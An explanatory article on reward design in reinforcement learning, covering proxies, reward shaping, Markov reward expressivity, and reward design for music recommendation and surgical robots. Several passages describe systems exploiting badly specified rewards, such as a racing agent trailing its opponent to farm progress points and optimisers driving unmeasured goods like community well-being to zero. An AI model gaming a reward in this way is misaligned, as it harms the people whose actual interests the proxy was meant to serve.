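# Tasks without a programmable success measure: music selection, robotic surgery and learning from people

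## What a reward function requires of the programmer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this number before the system starts work. Researchers have used the method to master the board game Go and to beat champion players of a driving game. The method needs a rule that a machine can evaluate, and nobody knows how to write one for some tasks, such as choosing music for one listener or operating on a patient. The goals of these two tasks are clear enough in ordinary language. The listener should enjoy the music, and the patient should recover without needless harm. The difficulty is expressing either goal as a calculation on the data that a music player or a surgical robot receives.

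A success measure is a number meant to measure how well a person or system did a task. A reward function is the rule that turns what a system observes into the number it learns to maximise. Programming time is when people write the code, before the system is used, and run time is when the system is working.

### How the learning works

At each step the system receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. The sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task is a trajectory. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines it as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) starts from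 this definition.

Rewards arrive one at a time, so the system needs a way to total them. The usual total is the return, a discounted sum:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the first action, $r_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

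Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a mark on the floor. Its programmer sets a reward of −1 for every move that ends somewhere else and +10 for the move that ends on the mark, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot arrives on its third move, the rewards are −1, −1 and 10, and the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A route with one extra move has a return of 4.58. The shorter route scores higher, although the programmer wrote nothing about routes. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance events, weighted by their probability.

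One common way to find a good policy is Q-learning, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used for their experiments. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

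The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate, $s'$ is the situation that came next, and the "max" takes the highest estimate among the actions $b$ available there. Suppose the robot's estimates all start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After the first three-move trip, the estimate for the last move is 5 and the estimate for the middle move is −0.5. If the robot drives the same route again, the middle estimate rises to 1.5, because the move after it now has an estimate of 5. Over many trips, the reward at the mark raises the estimates for earlier and earlier moves.

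In that update, only $r$ expresses the programmer's goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards as abstract signals whose source and meaning make no difference to the theory or the algorithms. The same few lines of code can therefore serve for a board game or a robot arm, but they will also maximise a badly chosen reward as readily as a good one.

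### What the designer wants, what the rule computes, what the data contain

The designer's wish, the rule in the program and the data that the rule can read are different things, though they are easily confused. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours fast progress and discourages driving on grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava, which she had not planned for.

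Alice would want the robot to avoid lava, but her rule has no term for it. The classifier has never processed lava either, so it outputs a meaningless label, the rule turns the label into an arbitrary reward, and the robot may well drive in. To prevent this, Alice needs both a classifier that distinguishes lava from dirt and a rule that uses its output to penalize lava. She has to get both right when she programs the robot, even for terrain she has not thought of.

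Much of the field assumes something like the reward hypothesis, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. If this is true, the right reward exists even if Alice missed it. The programmer still has to find the function, and its inputs must be things that the machine will receive at run time.

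### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto are the source of a distinction that makes this problem precise. They took it from evolution. An animal's fitness is its reproductive success, which no animal computes; what drives its learning is a set of built-in rewards, such as the taste of food. In their framework a fitness function scores a system's whole history from outside, while a separate reward function drives the learning inside. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put a human designer in evolution's place. In slightly simplified notation, the designer's problem is to find

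$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(h) \mid h \sim \langle A(R), M \rangle\,]$$

$R$ is a candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the designer could write. $A(R)$ is the learning system when it trains on $R$, and $M$ is the environment in which it acts. Running the system in $M$ produces a history $h$ of everything it observed and did. $F(h)$ is the designer's own score for that history, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. "Arg max" means the $R$ for which this average is highest, that is, the reward function whose trained policy does best by the designer's own criterion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call choosing this function the reward design problem.

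Setting the reward function $R$ equal to the fitness function $F$ can work poorly. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world, a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. A creature gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different set of values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A reward function that rewarded only not being hungry did very poorly. The best one also penalized thirst. Under it, a hungry creature received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Fitness peaked when the difference between these values, the thirst penalty, was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that penalty beat the reward functions that ignored thirst.

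Sorg and colleagues found a starker case with a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one roughly every 170. A reward that gave most of its weight to actions the bird had not tried recently, and a little to eating, raised the rate to one every 13 steps. This reward helped because the bird was a limited learner, whose model of the world could not predict where the worm would be. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would not need such a reward, and in another of their experiments the advantage disappeared once the bird could plan far enough ahead.

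So a programmer who knows the goal exactly may still have to write a reward function that differs from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the programmer is limited too, and may write the wrong function by mistake.

Someone must also be able to evaluate $F$, a requirement that matters most for music and surgery. In both experiments, $F$ was a counter inside a simulation, so the experimenters could easily score thousands of lifetimes and keep the best reward function. Without such a counter, the formula still fairly describes what the designer wants, but nobody can carry out the search.

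In practice, designers mostly work by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the designer proposes a reward function, trains a policy on it, evaluates the behaviour, revises the function and repeats. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent". A reward given only for completing the task may match the designer's intention well but come so rarely that the system hardly learns. Extra rewards for partial progress speed up learning but can pull the behaviour away from what the designer intended. Evaluating the behaviour means applying $F$ again, and the loop helps only as far as that evaluation is sound.

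### Tasks where the rule is easy to write

For the robot and the mark, the program subtracts the mark's coordinates from the robot's position and gives a reward when the difference is small enough. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a program can verify it from the position of the pieces. Mathewson points out that the developers of the Go system AlphaGo described its reward function in two brief sentences. The reward is zero on every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Human players do not always agree on when a game of Go is over and who has won, so the developers used a version of the rules that gives every finished game a computable score.

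Rewarding a system only for winning can also give it too little information to learn quickly. Mathewson recounts that when OpenAI trained a system for the team video game Dota on wins and losses only, it learned about ten times more slowly than with a weighted mix of in-game signals that expert players had chosen. For the driving game Gran Turismo, Sony's developers first rewarded their system for progress around the track. If the opponent was fast enough, the system learned to follow it and collect points without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

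Developers could make these repairs because a program can tell who won a race or a match. They can see from the standings that a reward function is poor and try another.

A reward rule that is short to state can still be hard to program, though. *How to Get a Robot to Do What You Want*, a popular article on the engineering site Wevolver, presents as easy a reward function that gives 1,000 points if there is an omelette on the plate and zero otherwise. This takes one line of code only if someone has already built an omelette detector.

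### Music for one listener, and an operation

In the first of the two main cases, a person wants to enjoy the next hour of music. She may want something familiar or something she has never heard, and her preference may depend on whether she is cooking or has just had bad news. The player logs which track it played and for how long, whether she skipped it, turned up the volume or saved the song, and perhaps an occasional rating. The reward function would have to compute from this log how much she enjoyed that track at that moment. A programmer can easily write a rule that gives +1 for a finished track and −1 for a skip, but this rule computes a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that is wanted. It would also give +1 for every track that played to the end after she had left the room.

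In the second case, a patient wants to be well again, and a surgeon wants to remove or repair the diseased tissue and leave the rest intact. During the operation, a robot's data are mainly camera images from inside the body and the positions and movements of its own instruments, with force readings on some machines. Complications or recovery are recorded days, months or years later, in a medical record that the robot does not have while it is cutting. The reward function would have to compute how good a cut is, in this patient's anatomy, before its result is known. Parts of the job do resemble the mark on the floor, because a program can check whether an instrument tip has reached a given point, but deciding whether that was the right point takes clinical judgement.

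A camera image more or less shows whether a robot has pressed a button, but success in bathing a bedridden patient may depend on information that images do not readily give. *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests this difference as a possible explanation for why a method that judged success from images performed less consistently on simulated care tasks. The same difficulty arises in surgery, which is more complex and has more at stake.

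### Other ways to convey a task

Writing a reward function is one of several ways to tell a machine what to do.

- In direct programming, a person writes out what the machine should do in each situation, which for a sophisticated robot takes years of education and practice, as Grollman and Jenkins, in *(Machine) Learning Robot Control Policies*, observe.
- With a reward function, a person writes a rule that scores what happens, and the machine searches for actions that score well.
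- With demonstrations, a person does the task, and the machine learns from the recording, either by copying the actions or by inferring a reward function that would explain them.
- In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance and supplies its movements.
- With feedback, a person judges or corrects what the machine has done, for instance by rating it or by picking the better of two attempts, and the machine learns from those judgements.

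The methods overlap, since people often record demonstrations by teleoperating the robot, but they require different things of the person. The author of a reward function has to define success in terms of data. A demonstrator only has to be able to do the task, and someone who gives feedback only has to recognise a good result. Wevolver gives surgical robots as its example of teleoperation because the surgeon's policy is complex and she can work the controls without having to express it. A listener, by contrast, can often say whether she likes a song while it plays, even if she could never have written the rule that picked it.

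## Why some tasks have no score that sensors can supply

A task may lack a reward function because people cannot put their own judgement into a rule, but there are other causes. The sensors may not register the result, or the result may come too late. People may want different things, or may not have decided how much of one goal to give up for another. Most hard tasks have several of these problems at once, though each problem calls for a different remedy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) surveys the available methods and concludes that none works for every application.

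### Five ways for a score to be missing

A kitchen robot with a camera and a thermometer cannot directly detect whether a boiled egg's yolk is still runny, because the shell hides it. The programmer can use cooking time as a proxy, since eggs are similar enough for it to predict the yolk well. A stitch's appearance is a less reliable proxy, because a stitch that is too tight can cut off the blood supply to the edge of a wound and may still look as neat on camera as a good one. A hidden outcome is therefore a serious obstacle only where nothing measurable tracks it closely, and a better sensor may remove that obstacle.

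A robot that prunes apple trees could be scored by the weight of the harvest, but the harvest comes months after the cuts, and by then the weather has affected it too. That one number has to score thousands of cuts. Discounting can make this worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps after an action adds only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of its value to the return from that action. The programmer can set $\gamma$ closer to 1, but the orchard still has only one harvest a year.

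Two people who use the same massage chair may want different pressures, and one of them may want it gentler after a long run. Either could say so at the time, but the programmer wrote the code months earlier. She can leave the pressure to be set at run time, but the machine then needs a way to find the right value, just as a music player needs a way to find out a listener's mood. If one action affects several people who disagree, there may be no single right value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats combining such preferences as part of the general problem of making AI systems act for people's true welfare. It also compares designing reward functions to drafting contracts, since both require turning an intention into terms that someone or something else will act on.

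An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready. If a programmer asks for her rule, she may answer that the dough should be smooth and elastic, but the programmer then has to define "smooth" and "elastic". A camera and a force sensor might well register everything she goes by, but the programmer would still need a function that turns those readings into her verdict. She can check any proposed rule against her own judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences among ways of doing a task, and warns that the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

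A household robot that hurries will finish tidying sooner but scuff more walls. A camera can detect the scuffs, and the owner can easily say she wants both speed and clean walls, but the programmer still needs to know how many minutes one scuff is worth. People rarely put a number on such a trade-off. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* quotes Michael Littman and co-authors, who remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful value to a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork.

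### A suturing robot with two terms in its score

An invented case shows what depends on that rate. A programmer wants a robot to stitch quickly and without wasted movement, and the robot's clock and joint sensors supply both quantities. She writes

$$\text{score} = -\,t - 0.5\,d$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $d$ the distance in centimetres that the instrument travels. She then compares two controllers.

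| Controller | Time | Distance | Peak force on the tissue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 80 cm | 2 N | −100 |
| B | 40 s | 60 cm | 9 N | −70 |

B beats A by 30 points even though it pulls on the tissue more than four times as hard, because the score has no term for force. Changing the 0.5 would not put A ahead, since B is faster and moves a shorter distance, so it wins with any positive weights on time and distance.

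Suppose the robot can measure force and the programmer subtracts $w$ points per newton. A now scores $-100 - 2w$ and B scores $-70 - 9w$, so A scores higher if $w$ exceeds about 4.3. The choice of controller therefore depends on whether the programmer thinks an extra newton of peak force is worse than an extra 4.3 seconds of operating time.

No surgeon has stated how much to penalize each newton of force, and a sensible one would probably refuse to. The right penalty depends on the tissue, and a fixed penalty per newton is probably wrong anyway, since going from 2 to 3 newtons may do no harm while going from 8 to 9 may tear the tissue.

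### Optimising an incomplete list of goals

A robot trained on the two-term score would search beyond A and B for faster and shorter stitches, however much force they took. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a search leaves people worse off than when it began.

In their model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and her utility $U$, which measures how good the world is for her, rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible. If the world settles into a steady state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could raise the proxy by trading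 a little of that attribute for a little more of an included one.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

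In an invented example, the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in the order just given, and cannot fall below zero. Utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system shifts resources towards the first two attributes, it can reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is at its maximum of 20 and the proxy is 10. A designer who checked at this point would conclude that her proxy worked, since both had risen. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

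The main theorem shows that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the numerical example, the damage stayed small because attributes could not fall below zero, but in surgery they can fall low enough to matter.

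Some of the theorem's assumptions are open to doubt. It requires the robot to optimise the proxy completely, but a weaker system may stop while utility is still rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works, including this one, that discuss limiting a system's optimising power for that reason. The theorem also requires the goals to compete, but a clumsy robot learning to stitch may become both quicker and gentler for a long time, and the theorem does not establish how long. In the basic model the proxy never changes, whereas real designers revise theirs.

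Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two solutions. If the robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains, but this requires keeping a large and partly unknown set of things from changing. Alternatively, a person can update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If the robot might be wasteful, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

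Even a complete list of the attributes a person values would not be enough, because a system must also weight them correctly against each other. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and argues that the model should also cover proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the person's real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up that suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, a system runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the relative weights are wrong, the highest-scoring plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

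More generally, Cross and colleagues consider the outcomes at which no attribute can rise without another falling. Whichever of these outcomes people like least, some value function that increases with every attribute ranks it highest. This shows only that such functions exist, and Cross and colleagues say they have no estimate of how often training would produce one. For the suturing robot, though, a bad rate is easy to choose. Even with force included in the score at $w = 1$, B still wins, −79 to −102.

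### Goals that a Markov reward cannot express

The programmer of the suturing robot might guess a good $w$ by luck, but for some goals no good value exists. A Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function that captures them, where a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

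One of its examples is easier to follow in the form of an invented music player. The player chooses jazz or folk in the morning and again in the evening, and its only observation is the time of day. The listener wants variety, so either order is fine and the same genre twice is not. The programmer has four rewards to set: $m_J$ and $m_F$ for jazz and folk in the morning, and $e_J$ and $e_F$ for the evening. Leaving out the discount, which changes nothing here, the returns are:

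- jazz then folk: $m_J + e_F$
- folk then jazz: $m_F + e_J$
- jazz twice: $m_J + e_J$
- folk twice: $m_F + e_F$

The first two returns add up to $m_J + m_F + e_J + e_F$, and so do the last two. If both varied days scored higher than both monotonous ones, these sums would differ, so no choice of the four numbers can express the listener's wish.

This listener knows exactly what she wants and can say it in a sentence, so asking her more questions would not help. The player needs a richer observation instead. If it also records the morning's genre, a reward of 1 for a different genre in the evening expresses her preference. Adding history makes learning harder, though, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Surgical stitching poses a different problem, because a good Markov reward may exist but nobody knows its values.

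The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The researchers ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. But the algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies. Anyone who could write that list for a surgical operation would already have solved most of the problem.

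Another theorem, which seems closer to practice, shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even when no single reward function works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know exactly where the system will operate, which is difficult in surgery because patients differ in their anatomy. The proofs cover only finite environments and policies without randomness.

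### What experts write when the goal is known

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on ten papers about self-driving. For eight publications, researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had involved some form of trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and the related settings.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of 24 practitioners had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people from four American research universities do the same. Each participant had an hour to train Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature, choosing an algorithm, its settings and the four reward values. The true measure was again the number of steps without hunger, now out of 200. Participants received $40, plus $10 if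 their agent ranked in the top ten.

The researchers checked whether the best policy under each submitted reward function did as well on the true measure as the best policy under that measure. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the corners would vary, so a reward function had to work in both arrangements to encode the task, and more than half did not.

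The most common reason was that participants misunderstood how a learner uses the numbers. One participant, who considered thirst worse than hunger, gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each value looks reasonable by itself, but a learner maximises the total, so the best policy under these numbers was to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 a step. Overall, 83% of participants ranked the states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

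Booth and colleagues also found that reward functions can be overfitted to one algorithm or group of settings and do badly with others. They ranked 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8, changing nothing else. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms.

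Some of these people were experts only in a loose sense, since passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify and seven were undergraduates. They also had only an hour, and the experiment used one small grid world. However, they had a true measure that a program could compute, which designers of music players and surgical robots lack. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure is hard to specify for many tasks, and that their method would not readily carry over to them.

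### A signal that only means "done"

The programmer could simply give the robot 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, without weights or hints. Researchers call a reward "sparse" if it is zero almost everywhere. In the creature's world, any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success, and for two of them it beat every alternative among 107 reward functions that the participants had written. Even so, 97% of the participants added extra rewards.

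But somebody still has to detect when the stitch is "done". A program can perhaps recognise a tied thread, but the patient needs a wound that holds and heals, and that outcome is still hidden and still comes late. The signal also doesn't distinguish controller A from controller B, since both finish the stitch and score 1. To rule out B, the programmer has to redefine "done" as finished with less than a certain force, which again requires a number that nobody has stated.

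Learning from wins alone was slow in Dota, and it can be far slower in other tasks. If a stitch takes 20 moves, with four options for each, and only one sequence succeeds, a robot that moves at random will succeed about once in $4^{20}$ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Real tasks are usually easier than this, but because every failure scores zero, a robot can't learn from its scores until it succeeds by chance.

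The extra rewards for partial progress that designers add in such cases are called reward shaping. If the wheeled robot earns a point for every move towards the mark and loses nothing for moving away, it can roll back and forth and collect points indefinitely. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The programmer gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the mark, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ she adds

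$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential at the mark is zero, the additions come to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation, whichever route the robot takes. Rolling back and forth gains nothing, and the best policy stays what it was.

Safe reward shaping preserves whatever policy was best under the original signal. Shaping by feel has no such guarantee, and Booth and colleagues describe it as likely to change the best policy. But if "done" means only that the thread is tied, even safe shaping will only help the robot learn sooner to tie it, and the robot will use 9 newtons of force if that is quicker.

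## Music selection: what listening data shows about enjoyment

Unlike a robot that is rewarded only for a finished stitch, a music service has plenty of data to learn from, because every few minutes it logs that a track has ended or that the listener has skipped it. But how much the listener enjoyed the track is only one possible cause of each event. Nearly all of the log is what researchers call implicit feedback, which means the service infers the listener's judgement from her behaviour, such as skipping a song. Explicit feedback is a judgement that she states, such as a rating.

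### What the log records

| Record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Play | The music may be playing in an empty room. |
| Skip | The listener's mood may have changed, or she may love the song and have heard it an hour ago. |
| Share of the track heard | A driver or a cook may let a dull song finish because her hands are busy. |
| Save or like | Some people save a song to try it later, and others never save anything. |
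| Search | She may want the song for a child's party, and she can only search for what she can describe. |
| Return on a later day | She may be returning out of habit, and a familiar song takes up time in which she could have found a new one. |

Estimates of enjoyment based on listening data probably contain some large errors. *MuChator* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that background playback makes up more than 90% of listening time on Douyin Music, a Chinese streaming app owned by ByteDance. A listener with her phone in her pocket may be enjoying every song or may have stopped paying attention an hour ago, and the log is the same in both cases.

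Familiar songs tend to do well on nearly every row of the table, because people finish them, search for them and come back to them. A player trained on this listening data will choose familiar songs more often and so collect more data in their favour, but it can't collect any for songs it never plays. The listener may be happy with this, or she may have wanted something new for months.

### Two songs and one weight

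Suppose that 100 people hear each of two songs. Of these, 80 finish song A and 2 save it, while 55 finish song B and 10 save it. A programmer combines the two records into one number:

$$\text{score} = \text{completion rate} + w \times \text{save rate}$$

If a save is worth $w$ finished plays, song A scores $0.80 + 0.02w$ and song B scores $0.55 + 0.10w$. B scores higher when $0.08w$ exceeds 0.25, or when $w$ is greater than about 3.1. If the programmer thinks a save is worth three finished plays, A scores higher, 0.86 to 0.85, and the player will favour songs that few people skip but hardly anyone saves. If she thinks it is worth four, B scores higher, 0.95 to 0.88, and the player will favour songs that nearly half the audience abandons.

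She cannot determine the right weight from these 200 plays. She would need to know how much people enjoyed the songs, in which case she would not need the score. Predicting each listener's behaviour helps somewhat. If the service can guess which ten people will save B, it can play B to them and A to everyone else, and most choices of $w$ will lead to the same decision. The choice of song still depends on $w$ for a listener whose predicted behaviour is close to the average.

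### Rewarding a whole session

Scoring songs one at a time also ignores their order, which can affect how much a listener enjoys each song. In 2014 Elad Liebman, Maytal Saar-Tsechansky and Peter Stone treated playlist order as a reinforcement learning problem in a system called DJ-MC. The system planned several songs ahead, using a reward that combined how much a listener liked each song with how much she liked the transition from the songs before it. It learned both parts of the reward from the listener's own judgements. People will give such judgements in a trial, but few would do so after every song they play at home.

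Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, took their reward from ordinary logs. For each recommended track it is

$$r = \text{like} + 0.1 \times \text{share of the track heard}$$

where "like" is 1 if the listener pressed the like button and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the two parts and the 0.1 themselves, which makes a like worth ten complete listens. In the example of the two songs, treating saves as likes, this corresponds to $w = 10$, and song B wins easily.

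But listeners liked only 1.13% of the tracks in the data, which came from Yambda-5B, a public collection of five billion interactions. If people heard half of a typical track, the listening term would add 0.05 per track on average and likes would add about 0.011. Most of the average reward would then come from listening time, which background playback distorts, but a single like would dominate the reward for its session.

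A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, and the system maximises the discounted return over it, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Songs that the listener searched for herself are part of her history but do not count as the system's choices. Suppose she hears all of the first track, a fifth of the second and all of the third, then hears and likes the fourth. The rewards are 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 1.1, and the return from the first track onwards is about 1.00. Without the like, it would be 0.27. The first track therefore gets much of the credit for a like that came three songs later, which is sensible only if it set the mood. It takes a large number of sessions to find out whether it did.

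The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a choice more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Apart from a discount factor, each choice changes the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$\omega_t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor is the change in $\theta$ that most increases the probability of choosing track $a_t$ after the listening history $s_t$. $G_t$ is the return from that track to the end of the session. The weight $\omega_t$ is needed because a different recommender chose the tracks in the log. It is the product, over up to ten consecutive tracks, of the ratio between the new policy's probability of choosing a track and the old recommender's. If those probabilities are 6% and 3%, the ratio is 2. These products can become very large and make training erratic, so the researchers capped them at 0.5.

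The improvement is so far only an estimate, because no listener heard the new recommendations. The researchers held back the last week of data to estimate the return per session. One method combines a model that predicts listeners' responses with a correction from real sessions. It gave 0.631 for the new system, 0.618 for a recommender trained only on tracks that people had liked or finished, and 0.605 for one trained to predict the next track. The response model alone gave nearly the same estimate for the new system (0.5395) as for the recommender trained on liked or finished tracks (0.5384). A method that only reweights logged sessions gave 1.47, about two and a half times the average return of real sessions, so it is hard to put much trust in that figure.

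Matveev and colleagues also had the recommender simulate several possible sessions of up to eight tracks and play the first track of the best one. Predicted returns rose as it simulated more sessions. But they used the same response model to choose the tracks and to score them, and they acknowledge that the rise is not independent evidence of better recommendations.

### Estimating sixty days of listening from the first few

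An hour-long session can be too short to show whether a listener really likes something, because she can take weeks to find out. Spotify has therefore trained some of its recommenders on how often people return over the following 60 days. Nobody has 60 days of history with a show released last week, so *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the long-term result early. All its results from real listeners concern podcasts, not music.

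The long-term outcome is the number of days on which a person plays a show in the 60 days starting with the day she discovers it. The researchers had data on 8.77 million discoveries, with 26 million active days in total. On average, people played a newly discovered show on about three days, including the first.

Spotify ranks shows for a listener by multiplying the probability that she will try each show by the number of days she is expected to play it if she does. Suppose 10% of people would try show X and play it on 2 days each, while 5% would try show Y and play it on 6 days each. X scores 0.2 and Y scores 0.3, so Y ranks higher although half as many people try it. An older ranking used only the probability of trying a show and would have put X first.

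The early signals are the daily entries received so far. After ten days, the service has ten of a listener's sixty entries and can use past shows to estimate the other fifty. Zhang and colleagues used 200 older shows to calculate the average pattern of listening, how much shows differ from one another, and how closely listening on early days correlates with listening on later ones. These figures form the prior, which is the system's estimate for a new show before anyone has played it.

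An invented case with one early signal shows how the estimate changes. Past shows averaged 3 active days in 60, with a standard deviation of 1 between shows, and 1.5 active days in the first ten, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two averages have a correlation of 0.8 across shows, and individual listeners to the same show differ in their first ten days with a variance of 2.5. If $n$ people try a new show and average $x$ active days in the first ten, the new estimate of its 60-day average is

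$$3 + \frac{0.4}{0.25 + 2.5/n}\,(x - 1.5)$$

The 0.4 is the covariance, $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5$, and the 0.25 is the square of 0.5. With 40 listeners who average 2 days, the estimate rises from 3 to 3.64 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.70. With 400 listeners, the estimate rises to 3.78 and the standard deviation falls to 0.61. Adding listeners cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.6, because behaviour over ten days does not fully determine behaviour over sixty. The real model applies the same rule to all 60 days and repeats the update whenever new entries arrive.

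The remaining uncertainty also affects which show the algorithm recommends. For each show, it draws a random value from the range it still considers plausible, then recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally recommends a show with a middling but uncertain estimate, so the service learns more about it. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the engagement lost by not always choosing the best show. Roughly speaking, if early signals reduce the standard deviation by 30%, they reduce this bound by 30% too.

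The researchers first replayed recorded podcast listening in a simulation with 200 shows. An algorithm that looked only at whether people returned to a show the day after discovering it kept making poor choices, because next-day returns were not a good enough proxy to identify the best shows. An algorithm that waited for complete 60-day results did about as badly until day 60. The algorithm that updated every day did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that could see all 60 days at once. It lost nearly all of its advantage when the researchers replaced its prior with an uninformative one, so the method depends on having data from plenty of similar past shows.

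They then ran a two-month test in the Spotify app, on a shelf of podcasts the user had not heard before. Both versions used the ranking score described above. The control version estimated active days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a fixed default value. The other version used the daily updates, but without Thompson sampling's deliberate exploration. For recently released shows, the daily updates raised discoveries per recommendation shown by nearly 30%, and 60-day active days and minutes per recommendation by more than 50%. Across all shows, active days rose by 7% and minutes by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify later introduced the method for all users.

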